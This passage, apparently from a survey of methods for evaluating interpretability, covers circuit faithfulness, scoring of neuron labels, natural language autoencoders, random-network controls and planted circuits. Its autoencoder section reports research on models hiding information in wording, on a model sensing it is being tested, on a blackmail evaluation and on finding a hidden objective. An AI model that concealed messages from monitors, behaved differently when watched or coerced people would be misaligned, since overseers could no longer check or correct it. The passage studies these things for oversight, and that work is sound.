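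Part of that information concerns the object. Given "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to", the network wrongly ranks "Courtney" above "Sara". The restored heads carry information about "bone" that changes what the S-inhibition heads do, and the name movers then copy the wrong name. Replacing the object information with object information from a prompt about a snack corrected 107 of the 137 newly reproduced errors. The IOI algorithm doesn't use the object, so it can't explain these mistakes.

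The larger circuit explains the network better but is much less compact. Its improvement also depends on the test. With resampling, error agreement rose from 40.9% to 60.9%. Zhang and colleagues consider reproducing errors necessary but not sufficient for a good explanation, since a circuit could give the same wrong answer for a different reason.

### Fixing predictions in advance

Held-out prompts are a weaker test if researchers can choose how to score the results or what to exclude after seeing them. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) recommends setting numerical pass marks before the analysis, so that nobody can quietly replace a failed claim with a weaker one.

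In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026) studied five language models that sometimes write a wrong plus or minus sign mid-calculation. They used 1,000 cases to choose the layers that seemed to write the sign and an activation direction that represented it. They then recorded six predictions per model, with pass marks and rules for excluding cases, before scoring them on 2,253 new cases. Of the 29 predictions they could score, 23 passed, and they reported the six failures.

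They also predicted that subtracting the sign direction would barely affect one of the models, Phi-4, even though its sign decision was easy to locate. On new cases, the intervention changed about 4% of Phi-4's wrongly written minus signs, compared with 13 out of 14 for Llama 3.3 70B on integrals. The new cases came from the same problem generators, so the study didn't test altered prompts.

A prediction is most useful when rival explanations disagree about it. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, imagine a translation model trained on text where all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors. Data like this can't show whether a neuron responds to "doctor" or to "male", a limit that causal scrubbing shares, but a sentence about a female doctor can.

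Predictions should also beat a simple baseline. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to predict when Llama 3 8B would answer altered prompts correctly. They used interchange interventions, with each new prompt as the source and prompts the model had already answered correctly as the bases. When they changed the language of the IOI names, this method ranked a right answer above a wrong one 99.7% of the time, versus 76.7% for the model's own confidence. It did best in 8 of the 10 altered settings. This shows that a mechanism can help predict when a model will fail, though not which wrong answer it will give.

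### How the choice of dataset affects the difficulty

In a November 2026 LessWrong post, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) questioned claims by Goodfire, an interpretability company, that individual neurons are easier to interpret than researchers had thought. Goodfire had found that most neurons have one main role, and that automatically written descriptions predict their behaviour. While praising the research, testingthewaters asked which texts it used. One reason to study a model's internals is to anticipate harmful behaviour in unfamiliar situations, so success on familiar text may be weak evidence about the cases that matter most.

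testingthewaters suggests five harder kinds of text: new patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt, gibberish, strings known to cause strange behaviour, system prompts and similar documents that developers emphasise in training, and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. As a minimum standard, an explanation should tell us more about what the model will do than we would learn by reading the prompt.

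The post reports no experiments, so it doesn't show that Goodfire's descriptions fail on such text, but other evidence supports its general point. Lee and colleagues describe a feature for refusing requests that researchers found using chat conversations and that did not generalise to ordinary web text. The box circuit would also have looked excellent if tested only with questions about the first object. A claim about neurons in general needs to cover a much wider range of text than an account of the IOI templates, which can leave out gibberish.

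## Descriptions in words: predicting activations from a written label

Labels, such as Goodfire's neuron descriptions, are short texts that describe when a unit fires, meaning when its activation is high. A unit can be a neuron or a learned feature, and its label might be "fires on legal terms". To grade a label, researchers give it to someone who has never seen the unit's activations and ask them to predict those activations on held-out text. Because a language model can have hundreds of thousands of neurons, another language model usually makes the predictions.

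### Simulation

The standard test uses two helper models. An explainer reads passages on which the unit fired strongly, with the activation at each token, and writes a label. A simulator then reads only the label and some new text, and predicts the activation at every token on a scale from 0 to 10. The score is the correlation between the predicted activations p and the real ones a:

r = Σ(p − p̄)(a − ā) / √( Σ(p − p̄)² · Σ(a − ā)² )

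where p̄ and ā are the averages. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in proportion to the real activations, and 0 means there is no linear relationship. Here is an invented example for the label "legal terms":

| | The | judge | dismissed | the | appeal | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted | 0 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| Real | 0 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 10 | 4 |

Multiplying each prediction's difference from the average prediction by the matching real activation's difference from the average activation gives 16, 0, −4, 16 and 36, which add up to 64. The squared differences add up to 88 for the predictions and 72 for the real activations, so r = 64 / √(88 × 72), or about 0.80. Halving every real activation would leave the score unchanged, because correlation measures the pattern of firing, not its size. A real test pools tokens from many passages.

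Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI introduced this test in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023). They used GPT-4 as both explainer and simulator, and labelled all 307,200 MLP neurons in GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2. To predict a neuron's activation on each token, they averaged the numbers from 0 to 10, weighting each by the probability GPT-4 gave it. If GPT-4 gave 6 and 8 a probability of one half each, the prediction was 7.

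Most of the labels scored badly. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, report an average score of 0.147 for neurons in layer 10, compared with 0.718 for directions in activation space that the OpenAI team optimised to be easy to label. Only about 1,700 neurons had a label that scored 0.8 or more. According to OpenAI's announcement, GPT-4 still wrote worse labels than people did, though its scores improved when it came up with counterexamples and revised its labels after seeing the neuron's activations on them.

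A score may be low because the label is wrong, because the simulator misapplied a good label, or because the neuron does something that no short label can describe.

### Detection and fuzzing

Predicting a number for every token takes a lot of computation, so many researchers now ask the scoring model simpler questions. In detection, the model reads the label and several whole passages and decides which passages activate the unit. In fuzzing, it sees passages with some tokens marked and decides whether the marked tokens are the ones the label describes. The usual reference for both tests is *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024).

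Detection and fuzzing catch different mistakes. Suppose a neuron fires on the word after "court", and its label is "legal terms". The passages that activate it will mostly be about law, so the label scores well on detection. But it scores badly on fuzzing, because the marked words are often "has" or "on".

The results depend on how researchers choose the passages. Neuronpedia's *eleuther_fuzz* draws activating passages from different parts of the unit's activation range, so the score also reflects weak activations. In non-activating passages, it marks random tokens in the same proportion as in the activating ones. *Group-SAE* (2024) shows the explainer 10 random passages alongside 10 that activate the feature, which can help it avoid labels that are too broad.

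*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) scores both tests by AUC, which for detection is the probability that a randomly chosen activating passage gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen non-activating one. Guessing gives 0.5. The paper attributes most of the variation in scores to choices in the labelling and scoring pipeline, so a difference between two published averages may have little to do with the labels.

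### Why the strongest examples flatter a label

Bills and colleagues' score for a label came from 10 passages, five containing the neuron's strongest activations and five chosen at random. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, showed how a bad label can get a perfect score on such a test. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000", but its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". The five strongest passages all contain "2000". The label's mistake can only show up if one of the five random passages contains "2001". If one passage in a thousand does, the probability of that is

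1 − (1 − 0.001)⁵ ≈ 0.5%

So the test misses the mistake 99.5% of the time, even though the label is wrong about half of what it covers.

EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, gives the example of a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word 'stop'" is too broad, but a simulator that marks every "stop" can still get a high correlation. A label that mentions only "don't" is too narrow and misses the firings after "won't".

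Huang and colleagues measured both kinds of error separately:

precision = (strings that fit the label and make the neuron fire) / (strings that fit the label)

recall = (strings that fit the label and make the neuron fire) / (strings that make the neuron fire)

A label has low precision if it is too broad and low recall if it is too narrow. To measure precision, the researchers had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit each label and put each one in a sentence. To measure recall, they searched a large body of text for strings that made the neuron fire and asked GPT-3.5 whether each string fit the label. In a manual check, over 95% of the test sentences were valid.

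The 300 GPT-2 XL labels tested, all of which had scored at least 0.8, had an average precision of 0.64 and an average recall of 0.50. Their F1 score, which combines the two, averaged 0.56, compared with zero for labels paired with random neurons. The neuron labelled "days of the week", for example, fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia that mentioned no day.

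This test counted any activation above zero as firing. That makes recall a strict measure, because a label is penalized for missing very faint activations, but it makes precision a lenient one. Even so, the neuron didn't fire at all on 36% of the strings that fitted the label. F1 had a correlation of −0.1 with the original GPT-4 score, which suggests the original score can't separate better labels from worse ones near the top of its range. However, all 300 labels had original scores between 0.8 and 1, and a narrow range weakens any correlation.

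*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) found a similar weakness when it tested how reliably 17 measures identified the correct descriptions of neurons for which these were known. In GPT-2 small, ordinary correlation ranked first with a score of 0.99 out of 1, while correlation computed only on top-activating and random examples ranked 15th with 0.67. The weakness therefore comes more from the choice of examples than from the use of correlation. Plain accuracy ranked 13th. It is a poor measure for units that rarely fire, because if a unit fires on 1% of tokens, a label that never predicts firing is right 99% of the time.

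A neuron's strongest examples can also suggest a different label in each dataset. In 2021, Tolga Bolukbasi and co-workers described an "interpretability illusion" in BERT, an early language model from Google. A neuron's top sentences seemed to share one simple concept in one dataset and a different concept in another. Anyone who looked at a single dataset would have been confident in a label that covered only part of what the neuron responded to. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) lists this dependence on the dataset among the reasons researchers moved away from studying neurons.

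Some labels are too vague to grade until somebody decides what they mean. More than 30% of the GPT-2 XL labels contain the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items". That label could cover all Italian food or only pizza ingredients, and the two readings would give different precision and recall. Huang and colleagues suggest that explanations might be better written in a programming language.

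### What automated labels achieve now

In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) labelled all 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B for Transluce, a research lab, with separate labels for each neuron's positive and negative activations. Their main improvement was to generate 25 candidate labels and keep the one with the highest simulation score. Scores can differ widely between candidates. In one case, "mentions of stability, reliability, or questions about the quality of something" scored 0.08, while a list of word fragments including "ab", "stab" and "LAB" scored 0.86.

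The automated labels averaged 0.61, and human-written labels for a sample of the neurons averaged 0.55. This doesn't show that the automated labels are more accurate, because the team picked each automated label for its simulation score and trained the simulator on labels from the same kind of explainer. The simulator may therefore have been better at interpreting the style of the automated labels. The test passages were the 20 strongest examples plus five random ones, all held out from the labelling, so the problem with top examples remains. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that model behaviours sometimes depend on weaker activations that their labels may not describe.

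At Goodfire, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, had AI agents run experiments on neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a much newer model, before describing them. They report three results:

- A judge model that read only the description could tell passages that make the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy.
- Simulated activations recovered 73% of the restorable damage from ablating the neuron.
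- The descriptions made it possible to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The 95% is less impressive than it sounds, because random text is an easy comparison. If a neuron fires only on "verdict", the label "legal terms" will separate passages that activate the neuron from random ones almost perfectly. A harder test would replace the random passages with passages about law that don't activate the neuron.

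The 73% is stronger evidence because it depends on what the network does with the predicted activations. Suppose ablating a neuron increases the loss by 0.010, and at most 0.008 of that increase can be reversed. Running the network with the simulated activations would then reverse about 0.0058, which is 73% of 0.008. EleutherAI's *Generating text using nl to simulate activations* describes a more ambitious version for sparse autoencoders, in which a language model that reads the labels replaces the encoder, the part that determines which features are active. If the labels were good enough, the network would behave almost as before.

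Goodfire's simulation result applies only to strong activations. Tigges and colleagues justify this restriction by showing that the loss rises by 2.9% when they ablate the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations. If weak activations matter so little, a label that ignores them can have low recall by Huang and colleagues' standard and still describe most of what the neuron contributes. But the 2.9% is an average over ordinary text, and weak activations could matter more on the unusual kinds of text that testingthewaters listed.

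Progress since 2023 appears large but is hard to measure. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata recalls that the OpenAI project, which he started, found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. He now estimates that about 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job (a neuron's positive and negative activations count as separate poles). The two percentages measure different things, and Cammarata warns that the newer one depends on which weak activations are included and on what counts as one job.

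### When a unit fires and what it does

A label may accurately describe when a unit fires without describing the unit's effect on the output. Shone and Dunlap found a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that makes the model more likely to write "John", whether the prompt is about the password-cracking program John the Ripper or the author of the fourth Gospel. Transluce's label for when this neuron fires doesn't mention John. A label for the neuron's effect would need a different test, such as changing the neuron's activation and checking whether "John" becomes more or less likely.

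Huang and colleagues used interchange interventions to test whether GPT-2 XL uses the labelled neurons for the concepts their labels name. Given "The year after 2023 is", the model answers 2024. If the model uses a neuron to represent the year, copying in that neuron's activation from "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001.

They tried tasks involving numbers, verbs, times and places, and found no single neuron that could change the answer. They then intervened on increasingly large groups of neurons, chosen by their GPT-4 label scores for the concept, at random, or by how closely their activations tracked the relevant words in the test prompts. On most tasks, choosing neurons by label score worked no better than choosing them at random. It worked somewhat better for numbers, but the neurons that tracked the relevant words had much larger effects on every task.

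The failure of single neurons is weak evidence against the labels, because a model can spread a concept over hundreds of neurons. The comparison between groups is stronger evidence, because it shows that some neurons did carry the concepts and that the labels were little help in finding them.

### Natural language autoencoders

A label describes one unit across many texts. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method, developed at Anthropic, that instead describes the whole activation at one position in one text. It uses two language models. The verbalizer turns an activation into a few short paragraphs, and the reconstructor predicts the activation from those paragraphs alone.

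Both start as copies of the model under study, though the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that produced the activation. Training has two stages:

1. Claude Opus 4.5 reads passages of text and writes summaries of what a model would need in order to predict the next word. The verbalizer learns to produce these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce activations from the summaries.
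2. The verbalizer writes its own descriptions. Reinforcement learning rewards it when the reconstructor's version is close to the original activation, while the reconstructor trains on the same descriptions to reduce its error.

If h is the original activation, ĥ the reconstruction and h̄ the average activation, the score is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

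Always guessing the average activation scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The first stage typically reached 0.3 to 0.4, and the second raised this to between 0.6 and 0.8 for three Claude models. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports a replication on Qwen that reached 0.70, compared with 0.75 for Anthropic's version, which had five times as much training data.

#### Whether the text is true

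A description can score well without being true or even readable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore tested the descriptions for information they expected the activations to contain, such as a user's occupation when the conversation implied it. Performance improved during training on all five tests, but sometimes only slightly. On a classification test, the descriptions for Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 83% to 86%, so a large gain in reconstruction can bring only a small gain in useful information.

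The descriptions also contain many false statements about the text the model was reading. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the passage never mentioned. Statements about general themes were true more often than statements about names or quotations, and statements that recurred at several nearby positions were more reliable than those that appeared only once.

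The rate of false statements stayed roughly the same throughout training, even as reconstruction improved. One reason may be that a false statement can still help the reconstructor if it is on the right subject. When the researchers deleted individual statements, reconstruction worsened most when the statement was true, but it worsened more for false statements related to the passage than for unrelated ones. These differences were averages over noisy results, so the reconstruction score is a poor way to check any single statement.

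#### Information hidden in the wording

The two models could also learn a private code, in which word choice or paragraph order carries information that a human reader would miss. To test for this, the researchers reworded the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. These changes made reconstruction only slightly worse, and the effect did not grow during training. Shortening the descriptions or removing their contradictions worsened it more, but those changes also remove ordinary information.

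This is good evidence that these models don't use a code that depends on exact wording, but it doesn't show that the training method prevents one. In some early experiments that skipped the first stage, the descriptions became garbled while the reconstruction score kept rising.

#### Editing the text

Another check is to edit a description and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. When Opus 4.6 completed a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the description of its activation at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", along with related words, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two results to the model's activation. When the added difference was large enough, the model stopped ending the poem with "rabbit" and usually chose "mouse" or "house", though some of the poems were garbled.

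The edit named the new word, so it may simply have made "mouse" more likely. A second experiment avoided this problem. The model had to give an odd number, but its instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones, and it almost always gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd answers much more common, and increased them more than a random change to the activation did. The edit didn't mention any particular answer, so this is better evidence that the description had captured something the model was using. But the original behaviour was fragile and did not appear when the researchers tried the same prompt through Anthropic's public interface.

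#### Claims about what the model thinks

Researchers can check a description's claims about the passage by reading the passage, but they can't check a claim such as "the model suspects this is a test" that way. The verbalizer is a full language model, so it may infer things that the activation doesn't contain. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested such claims indirectly, by making changes that should make Opus 4.6 more or less suspicious. On six evaluations, the descriptions mentioned testing more often when the researchers pushed the model's activations towards a representation of being tested, and less often when they pushed the other way. Making the prompts more realistic also tended to reduce the mentions, though several of the differences were within the noise.

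These results can be used to compare conditions, but the percentages don't show how strongly the model believes something. In one evaluation, where the model could blackmail an engineer, the possibility of being in a test came up more often in Opus 4.6's writing than in the descriptions. The researchers sampled only 50 positions from each long response, but this possibility was missing even from the descriptions next to the model's remarks about testing. Such descriptions have helped automated auditors find a hidden objective in a model, but a thought's absence from them is weak evidence that the model didn't have it.

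## Controls: random networks, random circuits and planted mechanisms

An average label score of 0.80 is unimpressive if labels for an untrained network score 0.78. To interpret any score, we need to know what the same test gives when the claimed mechanism is absent. Researchers call this comparison case a null model. Tests with random weights have exposed misleading results from non-linear alignment maps and from a direction in one of GPT-2 small's MLPs.

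### Random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. In a standard analysis, parts of its brain seemed to respond. The analysis had tested a huge number of locations without correcting for those that would seem to respond by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar demonstration with BERT. The researchers gave the network random weights, ran it on 300 sentences from film reviews, and looked for correlations between the sentiment of a sentence and the main directions in which the activations varied. Some correlations were significant at the 5% level, but about 50 in 1,000 such tests would pass at that level by chance. The researchers deliberately left out the usual correction for multiple tests and don't expect these correlations to remain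 significant with it.

They also trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts something from a network's activations. It predicted sentiment better than chance, even though the network had learned nothing. This is possible because words such as "awful" reveal a review's sentiment, and random layers preserve information about which words are present. Shuffling the sentiment labels is a very easy control, but it would not expose the problem, because the link between words and sentiment is real.

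A better comparison is to train the same probe on many random networks. If B is the number of random networks, then

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the trained one) / (B + 1)

If 3 of 100 random networks match the trained one, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. With only 20 random networks, the lowest possible p is 1/21, just under 0.05. The researchers applied this test to three kinds of probe, using 100 random networks each time.

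| What the probe predicts | Trained network | Better than guessing? | Better than random networks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | BERT | Yes, in every layer | No, in no layer |
| Parts of speech | BERT | Yes | Only in the middle layers |
| Latitude and longitude of places | Pythia-160M | Yes | Yes, in the late layers |

The probe's success on sentiment is no longer evidence that BERT computes sentiment. BERT may still compute it, since its advantage over the random networks grew in later layers and a larger test might have detected that advantage.

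To test probes that predict the coordinates of places, the researchers kept the trained embeddings (the lists of numbers that initially represent each token) and randomised only the layers after them. Probes on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in coordinates. Random layers reduced this to about 38% by the end of the network, while the trained layers slightly improved it. This control tests whether the layers add anything to what the embeddings already contain. If the researchers had also randomised the embeddings, they could have credited the layers with information that the trained embeddings already contained.

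Null models that take less compute include randomising one block of the network or rotating the activations at random, each of which needs at most one run. A rotation mixes the coordinates but preserves the distances between activations, so it suits tests of claims about particular neurons.

#### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) used random networks to check the scores of automated labels. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on several randomised versions of each. One version replaced all the weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the originals. Another randomised the weights but kept the trained embeddings, and a third used the weights from before training began. For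 each autoencoder, they labelled 100 features and scored the labels by fuzzing.

Random networks often scored close to trained ones, especially among the larger models, though the gap was wider in the smallest. The researchers also ran the trained model with a new random embedding each time a token appeared, so that no word had a consistent representation. Scores then fell to near chance. Fuzzing can therefore detect whether a feature responds consistently to the text, but a high average score does not show that training produced the features.

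The labels for a random network may be accurate. If a feature fires only on "stop", then "the word 'stop'" is a good label even if the network was never trained. But a high score for that label doesn't show that the autoencoder found something the network learned to compute.

One possible explanation is that language is already sparse, because a text uses only a few of the many possible words and concepts. Suppose an activation is x = Dz, where z is a long list with few non-zero entries and D turns it into a shorter list. A random weight matrix W then gives

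Wx = (WD)z

The sparse list z is still present but represented by different directions, so an autoencoder may be able to recover it. Toy experiments suggested that random layers can also add sparsity. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more.

A measure that did separate trained from random networks was token entropy:

H = −Σ p(t) · log₂ p(t)

where p(t) is the share of a feature's total activation that falls on token t, measured on its strongest examples. A feature that fires on one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that fires equally on eight has 3 bits. Entropy rose in the later layers of trained networks, as we would expect if their features became more abstract, but tended to be lower in random ones. High entropy alone is not a sign of an abstract concept, because the control with inconsistent embeddings also had high entropy. It is more informative when the feature's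 label also scores well.

Comparison with a random network is a weak test of an explanation. Passing it suggests that the result depends on something the network learned, but a wrong explanation of a trained network could also pass.

### Random circuits

For a circuit, we can make the comparison within the trained network. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, developed three strict tests of a circuit. Each starts from a null hypothesis, which the test assumes to be true unless the data contradict it:

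- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the full network are about equally likely to score higher on a random prompt. Formally, |P(circuit scores higher) − 1/2| < 0.1.
- **Independence:** after the researcher removes the circuit, the scores of what remains are statistically independent of the full network's scores.
- **Minimality:** removing a given edge from the circuit changes its score more than removing an irrelevant edge does, more than 90% of the time. To obtain irrelevant edges, the researchers add a random path to the circuit and then remove one of the new edges.

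In all three tests, the null hypothesis is that the circuit is good, so a circuit passes unless the data contradict that hypothesis. A small or noisy test therefore makes passing easier. To pass the minimality test, a circuit must avoid rejection on every edge tested. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often a bad circuit passes the first two tests.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
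|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled programs (list reversal and X-Proportion) | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Dates | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The equivalence test counts how often the circuit's logit difference is higher than the network's but ignores by how much. A circuit whose logit difference is 0.01 higher than the network's on every prompt would fail, while one that is 4 too high on half the prompts and 4 too low on the rest would pass. Failing this test is therefore weak evidence of a large error. The minimality failures are easier to interpret. Removing about half the edges of the dates circuit, or about 20% of the IOI circuit's, had little effect on faithfulness.

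They also ran two easier tests, in which the null hypothesis is that the circuit is no better than random ones. They built each random circuit by adding random paths from input to output until it reached a chosen size. The IOI and dates circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the model's edges, and the other two were significantly more faithful than random circuits with 30%. The IOI circuit fails all three strict tests but is far better than a random selection of edges.

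The other easy test compares the damage from removing the circuit with the damage from removing a random one. Removing any of the four circuits found in trained networks did more damage than removing an equally large random set of edges from the rest of the network. But when the removed activations were replaced with ones from altered prompts, removing the IOI or dates circuit also did more damage than removing the whole network. This shouldn't happen if damage measures how much of the mechanism was removed. The effect disappeared with zero ablation, and Shi and colleagues concluded that removal alone is not enough to judge a circuit.

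### Repeating the search

A circuit can beat random ones and still depend on which prompts the researcher happened to use. Wu and colleagues drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000, searched for a circuit on each, and measured how much the circuits overlapped:

overlap = (edges in both circuits) / (edges in either circuit)

Two circuits with 100 edges each, 80 of them shared, have an overlap of 80/120, or 67%.

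Some of the variation came from the search method. EAP-IG, a widely used gradient method, changes the input in steps from the corrupted prompt to the original. It averages an edge's gradients over these steps, then multiplies the average by the total change in the edge's activation. Wu and colleagues instead multiplied each step's gradient by the change in activation during that step. Their circuits overlapped at least as much as those from EAP-IG, with similar faithfulness.

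Changing the wording had a much larger effect. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two groups according to the sentence template. Circuits within a group overlapped substantially, but the two groups shared almost no edges. Wu and colleagues argue that it may be impossible to find one circuit that covers a whole task. Circuits for copying repeated sequences can have different edges and still work on each other's prompts, so low overlap alone does not establish this claim. A more persuasive piece of evidence from Wu and colleagues is a case in which they patched a circuit from one sentence into another to encourage plural verbs, and the model favoured singular verbs instead.

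Overlap between circuits also needs a control. In models trained to have mostly zero weights, circuits for different templates overlapped more, but so did circuits for different tasks, to a similar extent in one comparison. The greater overlap between templates could mean that the models had merged those circuits into one mechanism, but the models may also have just been reusing the same parts for unrelated purposes.

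Results can also depend on the random seed, which determines things like a network's starting weights. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* warns that autoencoders trained with different seeds can learn different features, and recommends checking which features reappear in several runs. Even perfect agreement across runs would not show that an explanation is correct, because a biased method can make the same mistake every time.

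### Bounds for a tester who keeps looking

Researchers often check a score during an experiment and stop when it looks good, or concentrate on the prompts that seem most likely to fail. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) provides bounds that account for both practices, which ordinary confidence intervals do not.

For a score between 0 and 1, averaged over n runs, a standard 95% interval extends this far on either side of the average:

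√( ln(2/δ) / 2n ), with δ = 0.05

After 2,000 runs, that is about 0.03. The guarantee holds only if the researcher fixed the number of runs in advance. Someone who checks after every run has many chances to be misled, so one solution is to divide the 5% risk of error among all the possible checks. The check after run n gets

δₙ = 6δ / (π²n²)

and these shares add up to exactly δ, however long the experiment lasts. The interval after 2,000 runs is wider, at about ±0.07, but the researcher can now stop at any point.

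A second method gives much narrower intervals when the scores vary little. It tests a possible value of the true average, such as 0.90, by tracking an imaginary gambler who starts with $1 and bets against that value after each run. If the true average is 0.90, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20, so we can rule out any value for which the gambler does reach $20. In Asiaee's tests on IOI circuits, this gave an interval of about ±0.005 after 2,000 runs. For a circuit of 13 heads, it took 102 runs to show that the average score was at least 0.90, compared with 1,875 using the wider interval.

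The researcher can also run the interventions most likely to expose failures more often, then reweight the results to keep the average accurate. If one kind of intervention makes up 1% of the intended test but 10% of the runs, each result of that kind gets a weight of one tenth. Asiaee found that this helped find failures, though it could double the number of runs needed to confirm a high score. A researcher who tests 20 circuits and reports the best one needs a further correction, such as dividing the 5% risk of error by 20.

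These bounds describe only how precisely a researcher has measured a score. The IOI experiment measured how much of the behaviour returned after restoring the circuit's activations in a corrupted run. Three name movers alone scored 0.964, close to the 0.972 for 13 heads, because the restored activations of the name movers already carry the answer. The score was also capped at 1, so a circuit that overshot the network would receive a perfect score.

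The choice of interventions can matter far more than sampling error. One compressed version of a network that recognises handwritten digits had a fidelity of 0.99 when each of its units had a 10% chance of being swapped, and 0.69 when the chance was 50%.

### Planted mechanisms

Unlike these controls, a network built around a known mechanism lets researchers check an explanation against the correct answer. The simplest way to build one is to compile a program into the weights, but the result looks little like a trained network because most of its weights and activations are zero.

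Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, instead trained networks to contain a chosen circuit. They started with an algorithm and assigned each of its steps to particular attention heads or MLPs. Training then penalised three kinds of error:

1. The network gives the wrong answer on an ordinary input.
2. An interchange intervention on one of the steps does not change the answer as the algorithm predicts.
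3. A researcher copies an activation from another input into a part outside the circuit, and the network no longer gives the correct answer.

They added the third penalty to an existing method. Without it, a network could pass the first two checks while parts outside the circuit contributed to its output, and the answer key would be wrong. They trained their main networks until the second and third checks passed on every validation example, which usually took one to eight hours on a single graphics processor.

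Of the 86 networks in the collection, 85 come from short compiled programs and one performs a simplified version of the IOI algorithm. Their weights looked more like those of ordinary trained networks than the compiled networks' weights did, and the effects of ablations guided by an automatic search were also closer to those in ordinary networks. Gupta and colleagues mainly used the collection to compare methods for finding circuits. ACDC clearly beat one older method, a result that earlier comparisons had left uncertain.

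Researchers can also use planted circuits to check a grading method. They run the test on both true and false circuits and count how many of each it accepts. Suppose it accepts 95% of true circuits and 60% of false ones. Passing then multiplies the odds that a circuit is true by only 0.95/0.60, or about 1.6. If the test accepted 5% of false circuits, the factor would be 19. The false circuits should include nearly correct ones, because a test that rejects only random circuits is not very demanding.

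The two compiled circuits passed all three of the strict tests from Shi and colleagues. This suggests that the tests do not reject correct circuits, but it does not show how often they accept wrong ones.

#### Why success may not carry over

A test that works on planted circuits may fail on a language model. Each InterpBench network does only one task, so it has few features and can store them in separate neurons. In a language model, the same head may take part in many behaviours, and ablating it can disrupt all of them.

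The training also makes the circuit unusually easy to isolate. It pushes the parts outside the circuit to have no influence on how the answer varies, and it discourages backups, because a part that restored the original answer after an intervention would incur the second penalty. GPT-2 small had no such training, and its backup heads are a large part of why its IOI circuit is hard to grade.

Even the known mechanism of a planted circuit has limits as a standard for grading. Parts outside the circuit may add a constant that the network relies on, so zero-ablating them could damage its performance. They may also behave differently on inputs unlike those used in training. A failure on a planted circuit is therefore more informative than a success. If a method cannot recognise a simple mechanism under these favourable conditions, we have little reason to trust it on a language model.

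### The audit checklist

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* turns many of these checks into a list for reviewers. It asks whether a report on a circuit:

1. claims that the circuit is minimal or sparse
2. shows that the circuit is sufficient for the behaviour
3. shows that it is necessary
4. shows that it is small
5. tests it on held-out or shifted data
6. avoids relying on hand-picked examples
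7. supports its causal claims with interventions
8. compares the result with null baselines
9. repeats the work with several random seeds
10. explores ties during pruning

Some searches find a circuit by repeatedly removing the least important edge. If two edges tie for least important, the choice of which to remove first may change the final circuit, so the report should state whether the alternatives were tried.

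In a demonstration, a language model applied the list to a short made-up explanation of the IOI task. It found evidence for the first eight items but not for repeated seeds or ties. The model marks an item as failed if the evidence is missing or unclear. It only reads the report and does not rerun any experiments, so a report with a badly designed null baseline could still pass the item that requires one.

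The list also has no item for the choice of score. The same paper describes an imaginary audit of a study of a model that flags possible heart attacks. The auditors reproduce the main results and find the prompts sound, but the study measured only the probability of the answer "urgent". When the auditors switch to the logit difference between "urgent" and "non urgent", several supposedly important components have almost no effect or the opposite effect, and the central claim fails. The paper warns against treating a completed checklist as proof that a study is right.

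## Usefulness: whether the explanation helps someone do a task

An explanation could pass every item on that checklist and still be useless. Some researchers therefore prefer to grade explanations by what they let a person or a program do, such as predict when a model will fail, change one of its behaviours or find a hidden goal. Graders can score these tasks without knowing the true mechanism, because they can observe whether the model fails, and whoever planted a hidden goal knows what it is.

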